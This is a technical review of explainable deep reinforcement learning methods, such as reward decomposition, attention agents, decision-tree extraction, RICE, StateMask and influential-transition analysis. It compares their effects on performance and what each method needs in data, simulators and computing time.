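Developers can use a finished agent as the default policy and train a new agent on top of it. The new agent then takes over where the old one is noticeably weak, so developers learn something about the old agent's mistakes but little about its good decisions. Jacq and colleagues tried this on 60 Atari games, using defaults that had reached half of their eventual performance. With a penalty of 0.05, the median score rose faster than that of agents trained from scratch but ended no higher. It ended significantly higher when they chose the best penalty for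 each game.

### Splitting the reward into parts

*Reward decomposition* helps explain why an agent chooses an action, which lazy-MDPs do not. The single reward an agent receives is often a sum of several. In a racing game, for example, an agent may swerve to avoid an obstacle or to get closer to the goal, and its total action values do not distinguish the two. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, by Erwig, Fern and colleagues, programmers label the types of reward before learning begins. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, develops the idea for reinforcement learning agents in general.

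The agent learns a separate action value Qᵢ for each type of reward i, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose a racing agent can swerve around an obstacle or drive straight on:

| Type of reward | Swerve | Straight on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Damage | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Progress | 6 | 11 | −5 |
| Fuel | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **1** | **+1** |

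The agent swerves because swerving lowers the expected losses from crashes and damage, although it also slows progress and uses more fuel. This explanation is local, but it accounts for future rewards because each number is an action value for one type of reward.

With ten or more types of reward, the full list of differences can be hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the example, the disadvantages total 6 and the advantage on crashes is only 4, so the set must also include damage, for a total of 7. The explanation then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of those advantages necessary. Without the advantage on damage, only 4 points would remain, and the disadvantage of 5 on progress is enough to outweigh them. The short explanation,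 which leaves out fuel, is that the agent swerves to avoid crashes and damage despite slower progress.

### Learning parts that belong together

These explanations are accurate only if every part describes the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues update each part after a transition by

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a⁺) − Qᵢ(s, a)],

where rᵢ is the reward of type i and a⁺ is the action with the highest *total* value in the next state. Adding these updates together gives the ordinary Q-learning update. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that when the agent stores its values in a table, and under the usual conditions for Q-learning, the total converges to the best action values and each part converges to its correct share. They have no such proof for neural networks, although they adapt the method to them.

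An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), calculates the value of each part of the reward as if the agent will next take the best action for that part alone. The values can therefore be inconsistent with one another. In a grid containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster, the HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate values showed why. The gold value was calculated as if the agent would go back for gold, and the treasure value as if it would collect the treasure. Walking into the wall therefore appeared to keep both rewards available, while stepping onto the treasure would end the episode.

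Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the true values on this small grid. The parts learned by their method ended up very close to these values, while those learned by HRA remained far off. To produce a truthful explanation, the algorithm therefore has to keep the parts consistent as well as split the reward.

### Finding faults in the parts

In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket, Juozapaitis and colleagues separated the rewards for landing safely, crashing and using fuel from the *shaping rewards*, extra rewards that guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. They were surprised to find that shaping rewards dominated almost all of the agent's choices. Even near the pad, where they expected avoiding a crash to matter most, the explanation for firing the main engine consisted of speed and distance to the pad.

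A developer would want to know this, since the shaping rewards are only a means of getting the rocket to land. But it does not necessarily mean that the agent attaches little value to landing safely. Each explanation compares two actions, each followed by the agent's usual policy. If the agent expects to land safely after either one, the expected crash penalty will be nearly the same for both.

The separate values also exposed a fault in training. For some types of reward that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed, the HRA agent had learned huge positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. The optimiser had produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. A developer who saw only the totals would probably have missed the fault, because a positive total is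 not suspicious.

These cases show the method can help experts debug an agent, and later user studies examined whether it helps other people. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to many actor-critic algorithms, in which one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates their value. It uses the separate value estimates to diagnose problems during agent design. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines such estimates with a global summary of the agent's behaviour.

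Developers have to name the types of reward before training, and the environment has to report each one separately. Their choice of types limits what the explanations can show. If they had combined crashes and damage in the racing example, the explanations couldn't show which of the two mattered more. There may be no natural way to split a single reward for winning a game.

Nobody can recover the parts from a trained agent's action values, because many different sets of parts add up to the same total. An analyst with a simulator that reports each type of reward could run the agent many times after each action and average the results. Those averages would show what tends to follow from swerving or driving straight, but they would not be the values the agent compared when it chose. Developers who want an agent that chooses by adding up the named parts have to train it to do so.

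## Whether explaining an agent changes its performance

Reward decomposition and lazy-MDPs change how an agent learns, so they may also change how well it performs. Bekkemoen states that post hoc methods, by contrast, do not affect performance. This could mean that the agent's network weights stay the same, that the agent takes the same actions while someone is explaining it, or that the whole system gets the same results once people have the explanation.

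An explanation method that only observes an agent changes neither its weights nor its actions. HIGHLIGHTS, for example, summarizes an agent's behavior without affecting it. StateMask also leaves the weights unchanged, but it replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones. This is harmless in a simulator but would be dangerous in a car on a public road.

### When people act on an explanation

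Explaining an agent to the people who supervise it can change the results, even though its network stays the same. In Huang and colleagues' driving study, people who had seen critical states were more inclined to take over from the weaker policy than from the stronger one. Taking over may prevent a crash, or cause one if it was unnecessary.

Developers can also act on an explanation without retraining the agent. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Guo and colleagues used EDGE to patch an agent. They found the crucial steps in games the agent had lost and tried random actions there. When a random action turned the loss into a win, they stored it in a look-up table. The patched agent uses the stored action if it meets a matching state, and otherwise follows its original policy. This can change its win rate without changing its weights.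 How well the patch works depends heavily on the number of random actions tried and the size of the table.

Attackers can use explanations too, and according to the survey their attacks work better when the explanation is more faithful. Explanations can also help defend an agent. In the game You-Shall-Not-Pass, an opponent can beat the runner by pretending to fall. Guo and colleagues used EDGE to find the moments when this trick worked, hid the opponent from the runner at those moments, and raised the runner's win rate significantly.

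Bekkemoen's claim is therefore true of the agent but not of the system it belongs to. A company that shows its safety drivers a policy summary should expect its crash rate to change, and would have to measure whether it rises or falls.

### Whether built-in explanations improve performance

Bekkemoen makes the bolder claim that intrinsic methods usually leave performance unchanged or improve it. The evidence comes from 11 of the 61 intrinsic studies in the review. To support the claim, a study needs to compare two agents that differ only in the part that produces the explanation, but most of these comparisons also change something else.

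*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent with an *attention* mechanism, which gives different parts of the screen different weights and passes on only a compressed summary. The weights also show which parts of the screen the agent is attending to. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 407% of the human level, compared with 284.5% and 45% for two agents without attention. But those two agents also used a different and deeper network to process the screen. Their scores differ by about twice the attention agent's lead over the better one, so the choice of network clearly matters a great deal.

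Mott and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on seven games, changing only how the agent decides where to look. Their design scored a median of 541%, compared with about 275% for each of the two alternatives. Because all three agents used attention, the test doesn't show whether an agent with attention outperforms one without it.

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) trained an agent that sees only the few patches of the screen it ranks as most important. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, they report that it scored 914 in a car racing game and 1,125 in a shooting game, where 900 and 750 count as solving the task. They call these scores comparable with the best existing results. But the agent also has fewer than 4,000 parameters, about a thousandth of the usual number, and they trained it by evolutionary search instead of gradients, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of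 its attention to selected patches.

Two of the papers support only the weaker claim that performance does not fall:

- Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, found that attention did not degrade a network that steers a car. The network learned to predict steering angles from 16 hours of driving data, so the result concerns prediction and not learning from reward.
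- Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, made an agent predict meaningful features of its future, such as fuel use, and calculate its action values from those predictions alone. Bekkemoen reports no loss of performance and some gains.

Lin and colleagues' design could reduce performance because the agent can learn good action values only if its features capture everything that matters for the reward. Using the reward itself as the only feature would always be enough for learning, but it would explain nothing. Developers therefore need features that are both meaningful and complete, which may be hard to find in an unfamiliar task.

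Cultrera and colleagues (2020) reported better performance after adding attention. Kim and colleagues (2018), Wang and colleagues (2021) and Chen and colleagues (2022) reported the same for driving systems that produce text or a map of the car's surroundings. Pan and colleagues (2019) found that an agent needed less data when it forecast the outcomes of its actions. In two papers from 2017, Fukuchi and colleagues had an expert instruct the agent during training, and the agent later reused the instructions to explain itself. The agent learned better, but the instructions would probably have helped even if the agent had never explained itself.

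### A closer test, and the missing failures

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) come much closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. They added an attention module to an established network without changing the training algorithm or its settings. They tested a "region-sensitive" module from an earlier paper in the same way. The table gives average scores from five training runs.

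| Game | No attention | Nikulin and colleagues' module | Region-sensitive module |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 583 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 605 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 3,851 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 3,943 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,670 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 2,562 |

Their own module did about as well as the original network or better. They claim only that performance is similar, which is sensible because the scores varied so much that in Space Invaders the standard deviation was larger than the average. The region-sensitive module lost 92% of the score in BeamRider, although the two networks were almost the same size. Its developers had used a different training algorithm, which may explain part of the loss. Bekkemoen warns that an intrinsic method's performance is uncertain with any algorithm it hasn't been tested on.

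Small design choices had large effects. When Nikulin and colleagues made their module add up its output across the whole screen, scores fell in all six games. Another version produced sharper saliency maps but lower scores.

Failures like these are probably published less often than successes. A researcher whose explanation module ruins an agent's performance is likely to redesign the module or drop the project, and Bekkemoen's review includes only peer-reviewed studies. The region-sensitive module's poor scores are public because another team needed a baseline for its own module. Nikulin and colleagues themselves think that built-in interpretability often reduces reward significantly. Bekkemoen cites their paper elsewhere for the point that attention can hurt performance, but leaves it out of the summary of performance effects.

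Developers can build explanations into an agent without losing performance if they choose the design carefully, but the evidence does not show that explanations usually improve performance. The effect seems to depend on the task, since lazy-MDPs lowered the score by a fifth in one Atari game and doubled it in another.

### A readable copy of the agent

Some post hoc methods produce a second agent that a developer could use in place of the first. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, turns a neural network's policy into a decision tree:

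1. Run the network in the environment and record the action it chooses in each state.
2. Draw a sample from all the records so far, favouring states where the worst action would cost the most.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the network's actions in the sample.
4. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. Return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

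Step 4 runs the tree because the tree's mistakes lead it into states that the network would rarely visit. The weighting in step 2 is the same score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips, and it makes the tree most accurate where errors do the most harm.

Explaining a network with a decision tree doesn't change the network, and Bastani and colleagues found that the tree often performs as well. In Pong, a tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score of 21, although the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of the screen. A tree with only three nodes balanced a pole on a moving cart perfectly. In half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189.

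A tree can earn a perfect average score and still act differently from the network it was extracted from. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that scored perfectly on a simplified version of Pong. They then used a program that checks logical formulas to search for starting positions from which the tree could lose, and found one. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail from this position, though it may have had other weaknesses that nobody could check for.

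The tree's simple structure also made the fault easy to repair. The researchers added one node with a safer action for that situation and proved that the corrected tree never loses. A developer might reasonably prefer the tree to the network, but the tree is a different agent and needs its own tests.

Making a tree small enough to read can reduce performance much more. The table shows the smallest trees that reached each of three scores in Pong, where 0 means an even game and 21 means winning every point. DAGGER is an earlier method that treats all mistakes as equally serious.

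| Score | VIPER | DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, so better algorithms could reduce the loss in performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person cannot work through a very deep tree unaided, so size also limits how well a tree explains the agent.

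### Restarting training from important states

Some researchers select important states in order to improve the agent. *RICE*, by Cheng and colleagues, is for agents that have stopped improving. Training normally restarts each episode from the same few starting positions, so the agent may get little practice at the moments that decide the outcome. RICE changes where some episodes begin:

1. With a fixed probability, run the old agent for an episode and use a version of StateMask to find the most important state in it. Begin the next training episode there.
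2. Otherwise, begin from a normal starting position.
3. Continue training with a standard algorithm, adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

To measure unfamiliarity, one network learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. Its predictions are poor in states it has rarely been trained on, and the bonus is proportional to the squared error. The bonus fades as the agent explores.

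Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on eight tasks. They compared it with ordinary further training, with restarting only from important states, and with a version of RICE that restarts from randomly chosen states. The table gives the average final reward (higher is better) on five of the tasks.

| Task | Before | Ordinary training | Important states only | RICE, random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
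| Hopping robot | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

RICE had the highest average on all eight tasks. The version with random states is the most useful comparison because it differs from RICE only in how it selects states. Selecting important states made a large difference in driving and network defence. For the two robots it added less than half a percent, so almost all of the improvement there came from other parts of the method.

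Starting every episode from an important state made the agent perform worse than before in driving and network defence. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the agent adapts to a few situations at the expense of the rest. Starting a quarter or half of the episodes from important states generally worked best.

The RICE paper also gives a theoretical argument that RICE should outperform random restarts. It shows that an upper bound on the refined agent's shortfall from the best policy is lower when RICE selects the restart states than when they are chosen at random. This does not guarantee that the shortfall itself is smaller. The argument also assumes that better policies cover more of the states the best policy visits.

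RICE does not help much if the old agent rarely reaches useful states, because training then has few good states to restart from. It can also waste training on a state where the choice matters greatly but the agent already chooses correctly, though such a state can still be worth showing to a person.

### Finding the decision that training can improve

*Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether training on a decision could help. Its agents are language models that use software tools over several turns of a conversation. In one kind of task, the user makes a request that needs a tool the agent does not get until the next turn. The agent should wait, then use the tool. A researcher could train either response, and it is not obvious which would benefit from training.

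Variation in the reward is a poor guide. In a pilot run, the model correctly held off in every attempt that the researchers examined, yet the reward still ranged from 0 to 1 because of what happened afterwards. They therefore split the variance into two parts:

Var(z | x) = Var[Q(x, a)] + E[Var(z | x, a)].

Here z is the reward for this part of the task, x is the conversation so far, a is the agent's response, and Q(x, a) is the average reward after that response. The first part of the variance comes from differences between responses, and the second from later chance events. Suppose an agent is equally likely to give either of two responses. If each succeeds half the time, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it comes from chance. If one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it comes from the choice of response, and training can teach the agent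 to prefer the better one.

Chen and colleagues estimate the two parts by sampling several responses at the same point and replaying what follows each one several times. They also check that the reward reflects the response's effect on the task and that there is room for improvement. Among the turns that pass, they train the model only on the one where the choice of response accounts for the most variance.

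The experiment used the language model Gemma 4 and two kinds of task. In one kind, the user doesn't give a necessary piece of information until the next turn, and the agent must not act before then. Separate copies of the model were trained on the selected turn and on the alternative, then tested on 200 items.

| Missing item | Turn trained | Variance from choice | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
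|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | After it arrives (selected) | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Tool | Before it arrives | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Information | Before it arrives (selected) | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Information | After it arrives | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

The gain of 14.3 percentage points on the missing-tool task is convincing, because it was consistent over four training runs and a similar gain remained when the researchers announced the tool in words the model had not seen in training. The gain of 3.8 points on the other task is much less certain, and the results for the alternative turns are single measurements. The study also makes only two selections, each between two turns, so random choice would have had a one in four chance of picking the better turn both times.

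On the missing-information task, the researchers also tried training only on particular turns while rewarding the model for the whole conversation, and accuracy barely changed. The gain seems to require both the right turn and a reward specific to it. The best turn also depends on the model. With another model, Nemotron, they gained 4.4 points by training the response that came before the tool arrived.

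Both projects are consistent with the claim that post hoc selection leaves an agent's performance unchanged. RICE finds important states with a separate mask network, and Chen and colleagues make their measurements on a frozen model. Performance changed only when they used the selected states to update the agent's weights. A developer who wants to explain the updated agent has to select states again, because the old selection describes the previous policy.

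## What the methods need: simulators, stored data, value estimates and computing time

An explanation method's requirements determine who can use it, as well as how long it takes. The team that trained an agent can usually select states again whenever the agent changes, because it still has the simulator, the training data and the network. But a hospital considering a treatment policy might have only patient records, and an outside auditor might only be able to send the agent a state and see which action it picks.

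Selecting states after training requires either a simulator or a buffer of stored data, as Bekkemoen notes. A simulator shows how the finished agent behaves, but only in situations the simulator can produce. The data in a buffer may have been collected by a policy other than the finished agent's.

### Running the agent in a simulator

HIGHLIGHTS needs only complete, ordinary episodes. Other methods have to put the simulator into a chosen state. RICE starts some training episodes from an important state, and Grushin and colleagues rerun an agent many times from the same state to measure how much random actions would reduce its reward. A researcher can return to a state by saving a complete copy of the simulator's memory at that moment and loading it later, or by replaying the recorded actions from the beginning. Replaying works only if the simulator responds identically each time, and returning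 to step 800 takes 800 steps. Neither approach is possible with a real car on a real road.

StateMask needs no resets, but it makes the agent act at random while the mask is being trained. Cheng and colleagues, who developed it, accept that this may be too risky in safety-critical settings, but point out that a developer typically has to build a simulator to train such an agent anyway and can use the same one to explain it. This is a good answer for developers, but it does not help an auditor who has no access to the simulator or a team whose agent learned entirely from recorded data.

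Even a perfect simulator shows only the situations that happen to arise. If a situation arises in a fraction p of episodes, the chance that n independent episodes all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A situation that arises in 1 episode in 1,000 has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never appearing in 1,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a researcher needs about 3,000 episodes (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999). The 50 simulations in the HIGHLIGHTS experiments would have had about a 5% chance of including it. If a situation never appears in 50 episodes, it could still occur in almost 6% of all episodes, at the 95% confidence level.

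A rare situation must also score highly enough to enter the summary once it appears. The calculation assumes that the simulator produces the situation as often as it occurs in the real world. If a driving simulator contains no cyclists, running more episodes will not reveal how the car responds to them.

A user who already suspects that an agent is weak in a certain situation can save a lot of time by resetting the simulator to that situation. Bekkemoen describes a more general method, by Frost and colleagues and Watkins and colleagues, for agents that will face different conditions after training. The user specifies which states the agent is likely to meet in use, a separate exploration policy searches for similar states, and the original agent then acts from the states it finds. The exploration policy has to reach each state by acting, so the summary never starts from an impossible one,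 but the user still has to know roughly what the agent will face.

### What a training buffer shows

Many agents store their recent transitions while they learn, so a buffer of data may already be available. But earlier versions of the agent generated most of its contents. If a buffer holds the latest million transitions and the training algorithm updates the network every four steps, the buffer records the actions of 250,000 slightly different policies, along with any random actions taken to explore.

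A researcher can partly correct for this by passing the stored states through the finished network to get its current action values and choices. These are enough to rank the states and show a single decision, but not to show a clip, because what follows in the recording depends on what the earlier version did. If the finished agent would choose the recorded action 90% of the time, independently at each step, the chance that it would match 40 recorded actions in a row is only 1.5%. The clip might show a collision that the finished agent has learned to avoid, or a clever escape that it no longer attempts.

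Data from earlier versions of an agent can also be useful, because it includes a wider range of situations. A finished agent that always keeps to the middle of the road produces no recordings of what happens near the edge, but less skilled versions probably did.

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, make use of this variety. They rank whole trajectories collected throughout training, giving each step the score

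I(s, a) = [max Q(s, ·) − min Q(s, ·)] × |V(s) / V(final state)|.

The first factor is the HIGHLIGHTS score. The second compares V(s), the return the agent expects from the current state, with the return it expects from the final state, as a rough measure of how close the agent is to its goal. A trajectory's importance is the average over its steps.

In Lunar Lander, the five trajectories that ranked highest on this score earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The five that ranked highest on the HIGHLIGHTS score alone earned 117, and all of them ran to the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the new score made little difference (68.8 steps against 70).

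Clifford and colleagues then take the best of the top-ranked trajectories and test what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. At each step, they replace the original action with a different one and let the agent finish the episode. For the trajectories chosen with their score, the alternatives took longer in Acrobot and received less reward in Lunar Lander. For those chosen with the HIGHLIGHTS score, some alternatives were better than the original. But the researchers had picked the original for its good outcome, so it is not surprising that most alternatives were worse. This part of the method also needs a simulator that can return to every state on the trajectory, and it runs one extra episode per step, or 319 for a 319-step landing.

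The ranking is less informative when all the data come from a fully trained agent, because most of its trajectories are about equally good. Clifford and colleagues suggest looking for the few critical states within one trajectory instead. The method is therefore most useful for finding good behaviour among trajectories of mixed quality. It could mislead someone who wants to know how the finished agent typically behaves, because the best landing in the buffer may be better than the agent's average one.

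### Action values and access to the network

The HIGHLIGHTS score requires action values, which an agent trained by Q-learning already calculates. Many other agents learn their policy directly, for example by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Cheng and colleagues describe in their 2025 survey as one of the most widely adopted algorithms in practice. A PPO agent usually estimates the value of each state but not of each action.

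An analyst can estimate the missing values by trying every action in a state and running the agent onwards, but the number of runs grows quickly. With nine actions and 20 runs for each, one state takes 180 runs, and 10,000 states take 1.8 million. Clifford and colleagues, whose agents used PPO, instead grouped similar states and then filled in a table of action values from the agent's own value estimates. This takes much less computing time, but the grouping adds errors of its own.

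Some methods do not need action values. StateMask requires only the agent's observations and the ability to query it for an action, so in principle a supplier could let an auditor apply the method without revealing the network. Perturbation saliency needs the network's raw output scores. DRL-Monitor and Huang and colleagues' clustering need the activity of a hidden layer.

### Finding the records that matter most

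Nobody has a fully reliable simulator of a patient in intensive care, so researchers have to judge a treatment policy by *off-policy evaluation*. They use existing records, produced by doctors who were not following the policy, to estimate how well it would have worked. The estimate can depend heavily on a handful of records. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to find those records so that an expert can check them.

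They define the influence of a transition j as

|v₋ⱼ − v| / |v|,

where v is the policy's estimated return using all the data and v₋ⱼ is the estimate without transition j. Suppose the estimate for a state is the average of three similar records worth −2, −3 and −10, which is −5. Without the last record it would be −2.5, so that record has an influence of 50%. With 30 similar records, removing one would usually matter much less. Influential transitions therefore tend to lie where data are scarce, on paths that the policy would actually follow.

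A transition's influence can be measured by deleting it and repeating the whole estimate. Gottesman and colleagues derive exact formulas that avoid this repetition for two kinds of estimator. The first averages the values of similar records, as in the example. Once the original estimate is done, computing one transition's effect on one estimated value takes the same amount of time regardless of the dataset's size. The second is a linear model with D features, and analysing every transition takes roughly D times as long as the original estimate.

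What happens next depends on the results:

- If no transition has an influence above a chosen threshold, such as 5%, the estimate appears stable.
- If some do, an expert checks whether they are typical of real patients.
- If an influential transition leads to a state where the data contain nothing similar to the policy's next action, the data cannot support an evaluation, and no expert is needed to see this.

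Gottesman and colleagues tried this on a simulator of tumour growth, where they could calculate the true return. When nothing exceeded the threshold, the estimate was within 1% of the true return. When the data ran out in the way the last point describes, it was 38% off. In two other cases the method flagged transitions for review. The flagged transitions were typical responses to treatment in one case, where the error was 8%, and extreme outliers in the other, where it was 23%. A clinician could have told these two cases apart without knowing the true return.

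They then used real records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, from the public intensive care database MIMIC-III. The evaluation data contained 346 patient trajectories and 6,863 transitions. Each state had 29 clinical variables, and the 16 actions combined four dose levels of intravenous fluid with four of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The method flagged six transitions, few enough for an intensive care doctor to examine one by one.

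One transition had an influence of 29%. The patient's blood pressure had apparently dropped sharply, but nobody had treated it. The doctor saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable blood pressure before and after, and concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, clinically unimportant dip. In another transition, treatment seemed to come one step after the patient's condition suddenly worsened, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected each record, its transition was no longer influential.

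This is a convincing example of what stored data can do without a simulator. A person reviewing records at random would have been very unlikely to find a single reading that moved the result by 29%. But the method explains an estimate of how good a policy is, not why the policy chooses its actions. The hospital policy was also very simple, recommending the most common action among the 50 most similar recorded states. Which trajectories are most influential also depends on the estimator. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three other estimators to the same tumour data, each had a different set.

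### Retraining the agent without some of its data

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, use stored data to explain the decisions themselves. Their agents learn *offline*, meaning entirely from recorded trajectories. To explain a decision, they would ideally find the smallest set of trajectories without which the agent would have decided differently. Checking every possible set is hopeless, since even 60 trajectories form more than a billion billion sets. They therefore work with groups:

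1. Use a sequence model to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers.
2. Cluster similar trajectories together.
3. For each cluster, train a new agent on all the data except that cluster, keeping every other setting the same.
4. In the state that needs explaining, find the new agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's.
5. If several are tied, attribute the decision to the cluster whose removal changes the dataset least overall.

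Explaining the agent this way requires no simulator, but it requires training one more agent for each cluster. Deshmukh and colleagues trained 10 for a grid world with 60 trajectories, 8 for the Atari game Seaquest with 717, and 10 for the half-cheetah robot with 1,000. These agents can be reused, so explaining another decision takes little computing time. But if the original agent took a week to train, training eight or ten more would take about two months on the same hardware.

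In the grid world, the agent's decision to go right in one cell depended partly on a trajectory that never passed near that cell. A saliency map could not have revealed this, because it shows only the current state. The attributions also seem sensible overall. Only three of the ten clusters received any attributions, and the most influential clusters were about reaching goals and avoiding lava.

The Seaquest results are much harder to interpret. Each of the eight new agents disagreed with the original in 90% to 94% of states, compared with 2% to 14% in the grid world. Training on this data is probably so unstable that any change to it produces a very different agent, since it is unlikely that every cluster was essential to almost every decision. Retraining on the full data from a different random start would show how much disagreement occurs without removing any data. The two clusters that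 received the most attributions, 57% between them, were also the two whose removal slightly raised the agent's estimated return, from 86.0 to 87.3 and 89.2. This contradicts the paper's statement that the original agent's estimate was at least as high as all the others.

*TREX* adapts the procedure to agents with several objectives, such as running fast and saving energy. Its data come from the finished agent, so old policies are not a problem, but collecting the data requires running that agent in a simulator. *TREX* recorded 25 episodes of up to 500 steps for each of three weightings of the objectives, cut the recordings into segments of 20 steps, and clustered them. It then trained one policy on all the segments, as a stand-in for the agent, and further policies on data that each left out one cluster. Three simulated robots and three weightings required 42 trained policies in total. According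 to the paper, the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of clusters, and using smaller networks than the original agent's reduces it.

Some of the results make sense. With speed and energy weighted equally, removing one of half-cheetah's clusters raised the return for speed by 34% and lowered the return for saving energy by 15%. Recordings from that cluster show the robot taking small, slow hops, so a policy trained without them might well run faster and use more energy.

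However, all these comparisons are with the stand-in, which does not always behave like the agent it replaces. In a swimming-robot task that put most of the weight on saving energy, the original agent scored 51.3 for speed and the stand-in 69.8, a gap of 18.5. The largest change from removing any cluster was 19.5, barely more than that gap, and an effect that small could easily come from differences in training. The paper lists the mismatch as a limitation and suggests improving how the stand-in learns to imitate the agent.

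EDGE and the method in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* also work from recordings, but they need less computing time because they do not retrain the agent for every cluster. Cheng and colleagues warn in their survey that the fidelity of such methods depends heavily on the quality of the recordings, which limits what the methods can show about states that were not recorded.

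### Computing time

A single perturbation saliency map takes little computing time, but the time adds up over many frames. On the 80-by-80-pixel frames that Greydanus and colleagues used, one map takes 257 evaluations of the network, one for the original frame and 256 for blurred copies. If the same network also estimates future reward, a second map for that estimate requires no further evaluations. A video of 1,000 frames takes 257,000 evaluations, or a little over four minutes at one millisecond each. Blurring around every pixel, instead of every fifth pixel in each direction, would take 6,401 evaluations per frame and almost two hours for the video.

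The method in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* does most of the computing in advance, by training a separate network that takes in a state and produces a saliency map for every action at once. After training, explaining a new frame requires only one evaluation of that network. The training is worthwhile for someone who needs maps for hours of play, but probably not for an engineer investigating one odd decision.

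StateMask also requires training up front but reduces the computation needed for each explanation. If measuring how much a random action matters in one state takes 100 reruns, scoring every state in a 1,000-step episode would take 100,000. A trained mask scores the same episode with 1,000 evaluations of one network. Training it requires repeatedly running the masked agent in the environment and updating the mask, and Cheng and colleagues also played 500 episodes to estimate the original agent's return. When several agents act together, each one needs its own mask.

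StateMask alternates between updating the mask and updating a multiplier that controls how strongly the algorithm enforces its limit on the return. *RICE* uses a simpler objective without the multiplier and proves that the theoretical guarantee still holds. Both versions must run the agent throughout the mask's training, so a slow simulator slows both.

Guo and colleagues' basic version of EDGE trains one model on all the episodes and then applies it to new ones. Cheng and colleagues criticise EDGE for needing a new model for every trajectory it explains, which does not fit this version.

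### Paying during training or afterwards

Intrinsic methods also need an environment, but they need it while the agent is learning, when the developers have to provide one anyway. After that, producing explanations takes almost no extra computation. Comparing two actions with reward decomposition, or seeing where a lazy agent takes control, requires no further training or extra model.

The table compares the main requirements. "Stored data" means recordings the user must already have, and "network internals" means anything beyond the network's outputs.

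| Method | Simulator | Reset to a chosen state | Stored data | Action values | Network internals | Extra training | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | Yes, or recordings | No | Can replace simulator | Yes | No | None | Each new summary |
| Critical states | Yes, or recordings | No | Can replace simulator | Yes, or action probabilities | Only for clustering | None | Each new summary |
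| Perturbation saliency | No | No | The frames to explain | No | No | None | Every frame |
| EDGE | Only to record episodes | No | Many episodes | No | No | One model | Before the first explanation |
| StateMask | Yes | No | No | No | No | One mask | Before the first explanation |
| RICE | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, to update the agent | One mask, then the agent | Before and during retraining |
| Influential transitions | No | No | Yes | Estimated from the data | No | None | Each new evaluation |
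| Trajectory attribution | No | No | The training data | No | No | One agent per cluster | Before the first explanation |
| TREX | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, as tested | A stand-in, plus one policy per cluster | Before the first explanation |
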